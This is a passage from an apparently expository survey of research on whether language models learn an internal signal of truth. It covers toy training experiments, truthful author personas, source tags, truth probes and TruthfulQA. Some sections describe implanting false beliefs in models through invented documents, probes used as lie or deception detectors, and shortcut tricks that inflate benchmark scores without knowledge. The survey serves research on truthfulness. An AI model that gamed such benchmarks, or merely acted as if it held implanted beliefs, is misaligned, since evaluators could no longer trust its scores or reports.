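Suppose there are 100 attributes and half the texts are true. A model that ignores the first statement can expect the second attribute to be correct with a probability of

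0.5 + 0.5 × 1/100 = 0.505

The 1/100 is there because a random choice is sometimes correct by luck. If the model has learned the correct attributes, it can do better by checking the first statement. True texts with a correct first attribute make up 0.5 of all texts, and random texts that are correct by luck make up 0.005. By Bayes' rule, a text with a correct first attribute is therefore a true text with a probability of

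0.5 / (0.5 + 0.005) = 0.990

If the first attribute is correct, the second is correct with a probability of about 0.99. If the first is wrong, the text must be a random one, and the probability drops to 0.01.

Training rewards a model for learning this, even if nothing is labeled as true. In the example, the lowest average loss on the second attribute is about 2.97 for a model that ignores the first statement and about 2.33 for one that uses it. The gain is largest when half the texts are true, and much smaller when nearly all or nearly none are.

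"True" here means only that an attribute is the one that most often goes with a subject in the training text. If most texts in this world named Sydney as Australia's capital, a model would treat a text that named Canberra as unreliable. The clue helps a model extend what it has learned from the majority of texts, but it does not show that the majority is right.

### How a model comes to use the clue

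Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on such texts, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 99 percent of the texts true. The models memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches of training examples. They then predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even in the random texts, where that prediction was almost always wrong. Their activations began to differ between true and false texts in a way a simple classifier could detect only after about 7,500 batches, or around a million examples. At about the same time, the models began to assign a lower probability to the correct attribute after a false statement.

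When the simplest model reads the subject "the capital of France", it retrieves "Paris" from memory. It then combines this with the attribute stated in the text, giving the two opposite signs. They largely cancel out if the text also says "Paris", but both remain if it says "Rome", which makes the model's activations larger overall. The next step rescales all activations to a standard size, so everything else they contain, including the prediction for the second attribute, ends up stronger after a true statement than after a false one.

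The models needed some false texts to develop different activations for true and false texts. The difference still appeared when 99.9 percent of the texts were true, but it took longer. When all of them were true, it never appeared in the fully trained models, although it did in a simplified version whose attention was not trained. Training models only on true statements, as some have suggested, would give them fewer errors to copy but might also make them less likely to learn to recognise errors.

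Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for the pattern in real text. They used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled more than 70,000 mentions of events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1 percent were labelled false, and two mentions from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. This evidence is weaker than it appears because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. The event in "The minister did not resign" therefore counts as false even if the sentence is true. The result may show only that some articles report more events that did not happen.

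Their results on larger models are more convincing. They tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on sentences about which language a person speaks. After two false sentences, the model assigned the correct answer in the next sentence a probability about four and a half times lower than after two true ones. Shifting the model's activations along the direction that separates true from false sentences tended to raise that probability again, so the model evidently still encoded the correct answer after the false sentences.

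Ravfogel and colleagues also examined Pythia-6.9B, a model whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. After 3,000 steps, it completed 24 percent of factual sentences correctly. A classifier trained on its activations to detect whether the preceding sentences were true scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. After 20,000 steps the figures were 66 percent and 0.75, and by the end of training they were 88 percent and 0.83. Factual accuracy and the classifier's score rose together, without the long delay seen in the small models. They also found no sign that rescaling separates true from false text in Pythia, so larger models probably do this in some other way.

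A model that can distinguish truth from falsehood in this way may still write falsehoods, depending on the text that came before. After a run of false statements, the best prediction is often another false statement, and a model that recognises the falsehoods will be better at continuing them.

### Truthful and untruthful authors

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that models group authors who write alike. A health agency and a broadcaster may both write formally and agree on many facts, while conspiracy sites resemble each other in other ways. Joshi and colleagues call the features such a group shares a persona. A model that has learned a truthful persona could predict what members of that group would write about a subject, even if it had seen only some of them discuss it.

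They tested this with arithmetic equations. Each operation symbol had two meanings, and they picked one at random to be the true one. For example, a symbol's true meaning might be addition, so that applying it to 3 and 2 gives 5, and its false meaning might be subtraction, which gives 1. Each equation began with its author's name. Some authors nearly always used the true meanings, and others the false ones.

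The model saw three of the authors use all four symbols and another four authors use only three. Joshi and colleagues then tested how it would complete equations in which one of those four authors used the remaining symbol. If two of the first three authors were truthful about every symbol and the third was untruthful about every symbol, the model gave the true answer for an author who had been truthful so far and the false answer for one who had been untruthful.

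In a second version of the text, each of the first three authors was truthful about only two of the four symbols, and not the same two. The text still contained true answers for every symbol, but no group of authors was truthful throughout. The model's predictions for the remaining symbol followed no clear pattern. It tended to give the false answer for the most truthful of the four authors, because the most similar author was wrong about that symbol. It was therefore not enough for the text to contain true statements; authors who were right about one thing also had to be right about others.

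The false meanings in this experiment were as consistent as the true ones, so the source of a statement can help a model separate a coherent falsehood from the truth. But Joshi and colleagues had picked the true meanings at random, so the model learned only which authors agree with each other. Like the learner that Merrill and colleagues studied, it could sort its data into two groups, but nothing in the data showed which group was true.

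A small amount of outside information could settle which group is right. Joshi and colleagues tried this with Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions. They trained it further on truthful answers from *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and tested it on different questions from the set. An automatic judge rated 39 percent of its answers truthful before this training and 74 percent afterwards. Human judges rated 32 percent truthful before and 58 percent afterwards. Training on untruthful answers instead lowered the share to 10 percent according to the automatic judge and 7 percent according to the human judges.

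The model cannot have learned the answers from the training questions, because the test questions had little to do with them. It also improved on whole categories of questions that Joshi and colleagues had left out of training. Training on a fifth of the examples had nearly the same effect as training on all of them, which makes sense if the model only had to learn which group of authors to imitate. Training on ordinary trivia questions did not help.

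A simpler explanation is that the model learned to contradict the question. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer. On 83 questions about misconceptions from another source, training on truthful answers raised the score from 54 to 59 percent, which is within the margin of error. Training on untruthful answers lowered it to 31 percent, which a general habit of saying "no" does not easily explain. Joshi and colleagues say they don't know which features define the groups, or whether these features are more than superficially connected to truth.

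### Sources marked as reliable

What a model learns from new text can also depend on who wrote it. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) used Pythia models, mainly one with 2.8 billion parameters. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless strings such as "xyz" and trained the model on questions and answers about these people. Other training examples stated who each string referred to, for example that "xyz" was Cleopatra.

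Each of these statements began with one of two tags, which were also meaningless strings. Statements with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers. For example, if one of them said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "queen". Statements with the other tag never agreed with them. The model could learn which tag to rely on, as a reader might learn to rely on an encyclopedia more than an anonymous forum.

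In a second stage of training, the model saw statements about new strings, again with the two tags but without any questions. It then answered questions about the new strings better if the statement had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. The second stage rewarded the model equally for predicting statements with either tag, so the difference arose because the first stage had changed how the model learned.

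The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. It was also stronger when the weights were updated after smaller batches of examples. When each batch contained nearly all the examples, the effect practically disappeared, although the models also did worse in general. Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two possible explanations, one based on how the updates for different examples interact and the other on how the model stores and retrieves facts, but consider neither established.

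One result doesn't fit the idea that the model had learned to trust a source. The researchers also tested a third tag that the model had never seen before the second stage. When asked directly who a string stood for, the model did better with this unknown tag than with the reliable one. The researchers cannot explain this. The model may have mainly learned to disregard the unreliable tag.

A model that relies on the source of a statement can be misled when a usually reliable source is wrong. In another version of the experiment, the tags correctly marked which statements were true for 95 percent of the people and were misleading for the rest. The model gave more weight to false statements with the generally reliable tag than to true statements with the other tag, even though its training text contained questions and answers that showed which statements were true.

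These experiments used toy data, and nobody has shown that the same thing happens when developers train a model on ordinary text. When a prompt contains conflicting claims from real sources, models do prefer the claim from the more credible source, even when they can decline to answer, according to *Whose Facts Win?* (2026). This shows that they have learned which sources have a good reputation, but not that they gave those sources more weight during training.

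### Documents labelled as false

The most direct clue would be a label marking a document as false. Some ordinary text has such labels, for example on fact-checking websites, and a developer could add more. But they might not work, because during training a model has to predict the words of a false document with or without a label. It could learn to expect those words only after a label, but it could also learn the false claim and ignore the label.

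Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried something close to such a label by replacing their meaningless tags with "is" and "is not". When they asked the model directly who a string stood for, its answers showed that it had learned more from the "is" statements. Its answers to questions about the person, such as which country the person had lived in, showed no such difference.

Warning a model about false training data may also have little effect if the warning comes after training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on thousands of invented documents that treated a false claim as true, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F). They then told the models that this training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles. The models gave the false answers only slightly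 less often.

Training instilled false claims less firmly when they contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. After training, the model would use this law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model had already learned a great deal about gravity that contradicted the new documents, and much less that would contradict a wrong baking temperature.

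### Falsehoods that fit the rest of the text

A false statement can conflict with other facts. The claim about Sydney, for example, conflicts with pages that place parliament and the embassies in Canberra. The coherent falsehoods in Krestnikov's experiments had no such conflicts, because each false rule covered every problem of its type and nothing else in the text depended on the answers. Models did better against a coherent falsehood in a variant with a chain of checks, which Krestnikov mentions but did not test with the share measure. If that result holds up, a false rule may be harder to maintain in ordinary text, where facts have many consequences, than in these experiments.

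But these clues can mislead a model about an isolated fact. Suppose an early biography gives the wrong birthday for a minor composer, and every later reference book copies it. The error is predictable because all the sources agree. It appears among true statements, in careful prose, and in books from reputable publishers. Nothing else in the text depends on the date. Each of the clues would lead a model to accept the false date, and if the true date survived only in a family letter on a neglected website, the same clues would count against the true date.

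Popular misconceptions fall in between, since many people repeat them but some sources correct them. A model may reject a misconception if the corrections come from sources that are right about other things. If reliable sources repeat the misconception too, both its frequency and the reputation of its sources favour the false version.

A model can repeat a falsehood almost every time someone asks about it and still act on it much less often. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents and then tested them with a game about capitals. At one training dose, the models chose the false answer to direct questions in 95.8 to 100 percent of cases. But when the models had to use the fact to choose a card in the game, the false documents raised the rate of false choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with similar training on true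 documents.

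## Whether models carry an internal signal of truth

A model's output is only indirect evidence of what it has learned. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, report that after the words "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the sentence false. The model's activations may still differ depending on whether the finished sentence is true, and researchers use probes to look for such differences.

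### How to build and test a probe

To build a probe, researchers run many true and false statements through a model, ideally in matched pairs. A model processes text in a series of stages called layers. The researchers record the activations at one layer, usually at the last word or the full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole statement. They train a classifier to predict from these activations which statements are labelled true. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and labels the statement true if the total is above a threshold.

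One way to get the weights is to subtract the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones. Real layers have thousands of activations, but this example uses two. If true statements average (3, 1) and false ones average (1, 2), the weights are (2, −1). The point halfway between the averages, (2, 1.5), has a total of 2.5, which is the threshold. A new statement with activations (3, 2) has a total of 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 4, which is above the threshold, so the probe labels it true.

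High accuracy on the training statements is almost no evidence that a probe detects truth. If a layer has 5,000 activations, a linear classifier can nearly always fit any set of labels for 5,000 statements, even random ones. Testing the probe on new statements about the same topic rules out such memorisation, but the probe may still rely on something that correlates with truth only in that topic. For example, Beijing and China often occur together in ordinary text, so a probe trained on statements about cities may detect that two names are closely associated. Detecting association would help little with number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". If a probe trained on cities also works on these comparisons, it probably relies on something closer to truth.

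If Sobieszek and Price are right, such transfer should fail. Success would mean the model had learned some feature common to true statements, although it might not use that feature to choose words. The feature could also be something that accompanies truth in all the datasets, such as being widely believed.

### Early probes and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network as their probe. A later retest, *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), describes their design. They used two models with about 7 billion parameters each, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and tried the activations from five of the 32 layers. In each run, they trained the probe on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth. The probe was highly accurate, but the 2023 paper's title claims more than this test can show. The labels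 recorded whether a statement was true, and a model can read a false statement, or write one by mistake, without lying.

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then found that Azaria and Mitchell's probe, which had been trained only on affirmative statements, did not work on negated ones, according to *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024).

A probe that relies on association would fail in this way. Suppose truth and association each count as +1 or −1, and the probe's total is truth plus twice the association, with a threshold of 0.

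| Statement | Truth | Association | Total | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +3 | true |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 | −3 | false |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | +1 | true |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 | false |

The probe gets both affirmative statements right and both negated ones wrong. Testing it on the affirmative statements alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because truth and association always agree in them. If the training data include all four statements, only a probe that gives truth more weight than association can fit them.

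Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated statements about cities to the probes' training data helped, mainly because the probes then worked better on negated statements about Spanish words. Bürger and colleagues used two directions in the activations, one that separates true from false in both affirmative and negated statements and another that depends on whether the statement is negated. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on negated statements and found that these separated true from false as well as before. The original probes therefore probably failed because of their training data, and the model did have the information.

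### Truth and probability

A probe might also detect only how plausible a statement is. Marks and Tegmark tested this by measuring how strongly a statement's truth correlated with its log probability in LLaMA-2-70B. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about which country a city is in and 0.95 for statements about what a Spanish word means. For negated versions of these statements, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89, so false statements were usually more probable than true ones.

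They also trained probes on 10,000 texts with no factual content, partly to test how well plausibility alone could separate true statements from false ones. Each text ended in either the most probable token or the 100th most probable one. These probes did well on the Spanish words, where true statements are nearly always more probable than false ones, but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable.

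Probes trained on true and false statements transferred much better, at least in the larger models. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly labelled more than 95 percent of the statements about Spanish words. This is good evidence against the claim that a model trained on text learns no general difference between true and false statements, because number comparisons and translations have little in common besides being true or false.

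The truth signal seems to become more general as models grow. In the 7-billion-parameter version, comparisons clustered by details such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion version, true comparisons separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller". In the largest version, both separated in the same direction.

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the models use this information. They showed LLaMA-2-13B two statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and recorded the probabilities of the two labels. They repeated this while replacing some of the activations with those from a run in which the city was Toronto. The activations at the last word and the full stop affected the probabilities most, apart from those for the city's name and those that directly encoded the model's answer.

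Next, they shifted these activations in the direction their probe had identified, so that a false statement should look true to the model. If D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the size of the effect is

effect = (D for shifted false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means the shift changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model called the false statements true as confidently as it did the true ones. For example, if D is 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the shift raises D for the false ones to 0.59, the effect is 1.19 / 1.4, or 0.85.

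That was the actual effect in the 13-billion-parameter version when the weights came from the averages of true and false statements about cities, including negated ones. Shifting true statements the other way had an effect of 0.97. Other probes were trained on the same data by logistic regression, a standard method that adjusts the weights to fit the labels. They were about as accurate on the Spanish words, but their effects were only 0.33 and 0.52. An accurate probe can therefore fail to find the direction that most affects the model's answer.

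The plausibility probe makes these results harder to interpret. Shifting activations in its direction had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, even though the probe was bad at recognising truth. This may be because the test used Spanish words, where truth and probability almost coincide, but the researchers list the result among their unanswered questions.

### Searching without labels

All these probes learn from labels researchers supply. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find the same information without labels. They paired each yes-or-no question with both answers and looked for a probe that would treat exactly one answer in each pair as true.

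The two answers also differ in an uninteresting way, because one contains "yes" and the other "no". To remove this difference, the researchers subtracted the average activations of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and did the same for "no". They then adjusted the probe's weights to minimise

loss = (p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the probe's probabilities that the "yes" and "no" answers are true. The first part penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second part penalises indecision, since a probe could otherwise satisfy the first by giving every answer 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.05, compared with 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5.

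On ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2 percent accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' output probabilities and 83.7 percent for probes trained with labels. The datasets included film reviews and news topics, so "true" often meant only that a review was positive or an article was about sport.

Burns and colleagues also put questions with wrong answers before the real question, to encourage further wrong answers. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The probe's accuracy on the same model was 83.8 percent, slightly higher than without the misleading examples. At least in this model, the activations still contained the right answer when the output was wrong.

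The loss does not determine which group of answers is true, because swapping p₁ and p₂ leaves it unchanged. Burns and colleagues tried both labellings and reported the more accurate one. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle identify the true group. Joining a true statement and a false one with "and" gives a false statement, so the group that the combined statement falls into is the false one.

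More seriously, many features other than truth satisfy the same conditions. A probe that detected the most popular answer would also have a low loss, because if most people would answer "yes" to a question, they would not answer "no". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly points out that after the difference between "yes" and "no" is removed, the most prominent remaining difference may not reflect knowledge.

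Labels do not solve this problem if truth and popular belief agree in every example. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from common belief. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) states the general rule that if two labels agree on every training example, training a probe on one is the same as training it on the other. Only examples where the labels differ, such as popular misconceptions, can help distinguish them.

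### Belief and the statements in between

A probe could track truth perfectly without detecting anything that deserves to be called a belief. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) applies several criteria, some from Herrmann and Levinstein. The probe must be accurate on new statements and new subjects. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction must change the model's output, and must mainly affect the words that decide whether a statement is true.

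Herrmann and Levinstein also want a probe to measure degrees of certainty. An ordinary probe's score of 0.5 could mean that the model has no information about a statement, or only that the probe is bad at reading the model. Slocum and colleagues add two behavioural tests. A model that believes something should apply that belief in tasks where it is only indirectly relevant, and should not give it up as soon as someone objects.

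Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that most earlier probes fail partly because they allow only two answers, true or false. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no grounds for treating it as either. A probe trained with the researchers' labels still has to choose one. They also object to reading activations only at the last token, since the relevant information may appear earlier in the sentence.

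They therefore trained three probes, one each for true statements, false statements and statements that are neither. Each probe separates its category from the other two. The probes use every token, and a further step combines their scores into three probabilities. For the third category, the researchers wrote statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

They tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. They adapted older probes to answer "neither" when uncertain, but these often confidently labelled statements with invented names true or false. The new probe was more accurate, including on subjects it had not been trained on. Its directions for truth and falsehood were not opposites, so a statement can score lower for truth without scoring higher for falsehood. Shifting activations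 toward truth had a larger effect with the new probe (0.439 on a standardised scale) than with the averages method (0.155). The probe of Bürger and colleagues had a similar effect (0.411) but transferred less well.

Invented names such as "Staakess" look unfamiliar, so the probe may be detecting strange words rather than a lack of information. A better test would use a familiar person whose birthday the model has not learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad agree that their substitutes need checking against real gaps in a model's knowledge. If the third category holds up under that check, a probe could reveal when a model lacks the information to judge a statement, such as one about a stranger's birthday.

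### Typos, odd word order and translation

If a model represents truth in a general way, its representations of true and false statements should still differ when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Haller and colleagues tested this on ten models and four datasets. They added typos or stray punctuation to statements, rewrote them in the word order of the Star Wars character Yoda, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes for each altered version, so a poor result would not just reflect an old probe's failure on a new kind of text.

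They scored each method by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so 0.5 is again chance. To estimate how unfamiliar a text was, they used its perplexity:

perplexity = e^(−average log probability per token)

The invented probabilities for "The capital of Australia is Canberra" give a perplexity of about 17, as if the model had to choose among 17 equally likely tokens at each step.

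On simple statements in their original wording, Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96 with a linear probe, with a small neural network probe and when asked directly whether each statement was true. All three scores fell as perplexity rose, and the score for direct questions fell fastest. Scores also fell in the other datasets, and about as steeply for questions the model had answered correctly in a standard test. More training may not solve the problem. With the neural network probe, the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, had the steepest decline, while the score for Gemma-3 4B hardly changed.

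Some of this decline is unsurprising, because a typo in "Canberra" makes it harder to tell which city the statement is about. Unfamiliar text also doesn't explain the effect of translation very well, since translation barely changed the perplexity but lowered the probe's score considerably. The machine translations may have contained mistakes, or the models may have learned fewer of the facts in French and Spanish.

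Haller and colleagues conclude that models rely on a superficial resemblance to their training text. Their results count against a single signal that responds to every true statement regardless of wording. But if Sobieszek and Price's premise were correct, there would be no such signal even for statements with ordinary wording, and the probes did very well on those.

### Wrong answers that come from memory

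GPT-3's mistake about John Prescott is harder for a probe to detect than a typo, because the model may have recalled Hull much as it would have recalled his true birthplace. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied errors of this kind, such as the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, where he once lived.

They gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts to complete, each about a particular person or thing. To classify the wrong answers, they blocked information about the subject from reaching the position where the model predicts the answer. If this changed the prediction more than it did on average for correct answers, they counted the error as associated with the subject. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, which were mostly guesses about obscure subjects.

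The table shows how well two methods separated each kind of error from correct answers, on the same scale as above.

| Method | Llama, associated errors | Llama, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

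The probes were good at detecting guesses but only slightly better than chance at detecting associated errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, correct or not. Associated errors were also more common for popular subjects, making up 14 percent of answers about the most popular subjects and 1 percent of answers about the least popular.

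Training a model to decline such questions had the same problem. After the researchers trained Llama to decline questions that led to unassociated errors, it declined 82 percent of new questions of that kind. But it declined questions that led to associated errors (28 percent) about as often as questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5 percent).

Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because the researchers classified them by selecting errors in which the subject had a large influence. They acknowledge this, but the two also looked alike in tests that did not depend on the selection. However, the researchers examined only the answer the model gave. If they ran both versions of the sentence through the model and compared the activations, these might still favour Honolulu over Chicago.

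### Probing for implanted falsehoods

In most probe experiments, the true statements are also the ones that the training text supports. To separate truth from textual support, Slocum and colleagues tested models they had trained on invented documents, such as ones claiming that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F. They trained a linear probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted falsehoods and the facts those falsehoods had replaced.

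For most of the falsehoods, the probe agreed with the documents, labelling the implanted claim true and the original fact false. The main exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the false law of gravity. The model learned from text and made no measurements of its own, so its internal signal can only reflect that text, which includes earlier training text as well as the latest documents.

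The probe gave similar results when the researchers skipped the training and used a persuasive prompt that presented the false claim as fact. But prompted models often gave up the claim in a debate with another model, while trained ones usually defended it. Giving a trained model up to about 1,200 tokens to reason also made little difference. A probe's result therefore doesn't show how firmly a model will hold to a claim. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combined the two methods by training a model on documents to accept whatever facts its prompt contained. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model still gave up the claim when someone challenged it over several turns.

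Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test of whether any linear probe could tell implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. The probes recognised most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier but unremarkable events, such as a golfer's decision not to join a new league.

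The stricter probes may have succeeded for reasons that have little to do with disbelief. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and one of the probes relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text is. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on such documents leaves traces of their subject in a model's activations. Adding unrelated text to the training data weakens these traces, but it also affects how far the model accepts the false claim.

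Researchers cannot assume that a model believes a fact they have implanted. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that they have to check, using the same methods they would need for any other belief. For example, a model trained on documents about hot ovens might only act as if it believed them.

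## Popular errors, surprising truths and the instruction to be truthful

Far more people have written that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck than that it brings none. A model that always gave the most plausible answer would get such cases wrong, although it could answer most ordinary questions correctly. These cases are therefore a good test of Sobieszek and Price's claim that no prompt can make a model reliably describe the actual world (their modal limit). If instructing a model to be truthful helps it answer correctly even when the falsehood is more plausible, that is evidence against their claim.

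### Questions that people get wrong

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built *TruthfulQA* in 2021 to collect such cases. They distinguish two reasons why a model might give a false answer. One is that it has not learned a task well enough, as when GPT-3 multiplied 1241 by 123 and got 14,812 instead of 152,643. The other is that people often say the false thing, so a model that predicts text better may be more likely to repeat it. The researchers call these answers imitative falsehoods. For example, GPT-3 wrote that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis.

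Their 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. They first wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. They kept 437 questions and added 380 more without trying them on the model. GPT-3's low score is therefore partly due to how they chose the questions, and it does not show how often the model was wrong in general.

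An answer counts as truthful if it states nothing false, so "I have no comment" always counts as truthful. To avoid rewarding models for saying nothing, the researchers also recorded whether each answer was informative. GPT-3 did best when given a prompt that asked for the truth, with 58 percent of its answers truthful. The human score of 94 percent came from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each.

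Larger models did worse. The smallest GPT-3 model answered 37.0 percent of the questions truthfully, and the largest answered 20.4 percent truthfully. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model wrote only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

The trend is less dramatic than it sounds because many of the small model's truthful answers avoided the question, as in the mirror example. Only 14.2 percent of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 18.2 percent for the largest model. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not avoid the question, and no model did significantly better there than random guessing.

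To check whether the form of the questions caused the false answers, the researchers changed one to three words in each question. GPT-3 wrote that broomsticks can be used for flying, but when asked about mops, it wrote that they can be used to clean floors. Larger models did better on these altered questions. When the researchers rephrased the original questions without changing their meaning, GPT-3 mostly made the same mistakes. Both results suggest that it had learned the misconceptions from its training text.

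### Asking GPT-3 for the truth

Lin, Hilton and Evans tried six ways of presenting the questions to the largest GPT-3. The default prompt contained a few trivia questions with correct answers. The "helpful" prompt kept the trivia and added a story in which a Professor Smith is told to treat each question as being about the real world, to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The "harmful" prompt gave answers that a conspiracy theorist might give. The other three were an imitation online chat, an imitation blog post and the question alone.

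The first three columns of figures in the table come from *TruthfulQA*, and the last follows from them. All are percentages.

| Prompt | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative | Truthful, among informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (default) | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 | 18.6 |
| Trivia with instructions ("helpful") | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 | 33.8 |
| Conspiracy theorist ("harmful") | 12.5 | 97.7 | 10.9 | 11.2 |
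| Online chat | 47.5 | 75.0 | 23.3 | 31.1 |
| Blog post | 35.7 | 86.9 | 24.0 | 27.6 |
| Question alone | 28.9 | 94.0 | 23.4 | 24.9 |

The instructions nearly tripled the share of truthful answers, but most of the increase came from answers like "I have no comment". The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose by only 3.2 percentage points. The chat, blog post and bare question prompts, none of which mentioned truth, all did slightly better on that measure, so Sobieszek and Price were nearly right about this model.

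They were not entirely right, because GPT-3 did not stop giving informative answers at random. If it had, 18.6 percent of the remaining informative answers would have been true, and the share of answers that were both truthful and informative would have dropped to about 11.8 percent. Instead, that share rose to 21.4 percent. Either the model mostly declined questions it would otherwise have answered falsely, or it corrected some of its answers.

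This might still not require any sense of which answers are false. The instructions warned against myths, so GPT-3 could have declined questions about vampires or a government plot because their subjects seemed likely to invite myths. The harmful prompt made false answers more common without mentioning truth. The surrounding text therefore affects how often the model's answers are true, but these figures do not show that the model was responding to the meaning of the instructions.

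### Why later scores settle little

The trend toward worse answers in larger models did not last. By 2022, developers had tested several newer models on *TruthfulQA*. OpenAI had trained one on human preferences and given another a web browser, Anthropic had trained a model to behave as if it had read a prompt encouraging honesty, and Gopher's developers had filtered its training text more heavily for quality. Among the largest versions of these models, the larger ones again did better. The model with the browser did best but still scored well below humans. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025) notes that the highest-scoring models are now often the most capable ones, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

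High scores have become hard to interpret, especially on the multiple-choice version, which pairs one correct answer with four or five wrong ones. The original method measured the probability of each answer separately, but many people later showed the model all the answers at once and asked it to choose. This makes it possible to guess the correct answer by comparing the options. For example, if a question about Australia's capital offered "Sydney", "It is Sydney", "The city of Sydney" and "Canberra", someone who had never heard of Australia could guess that the three similar options are versions of one mistake and pick the fourth.

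*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a decision tree, a short series of simple tests, could score 79.6 percent on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. A language model with that score could therefore be using such tricks, though the result doesn't show that any model does.

A two-choice test removes the odd one out, but the wording can still give the answer away. According to *Judging by the cover*, a web page about the benchmark's weaknesses, 25 percent of the true answers begin with a negation such as "No", compared with 6 percent of the false ones. Suppose a program always picks the answer that begins with a negation, and guesses if both or neither do. If the wording of the two answers were independent, it would be right in

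0.25 × 0.94 + 0.72 / 2 = 0.595

or about 60 percent of cases. The 0.72 is the share of pairs in which the program has to guess. True answers also tend to be slightly longer and more hedged, so a model that merely preferred cautious wording would score above chance. The questions and their answers have also been public since 2021, and later models may have learned some of them from their training text.

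### What is true and what sounds true

Cautious wording would not help a model that has to label a short statement true or false. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, used such statements to test four base models whose developers had published copies from many stages of training. The models were OLMo3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Apertus with 8 and 70 billion.

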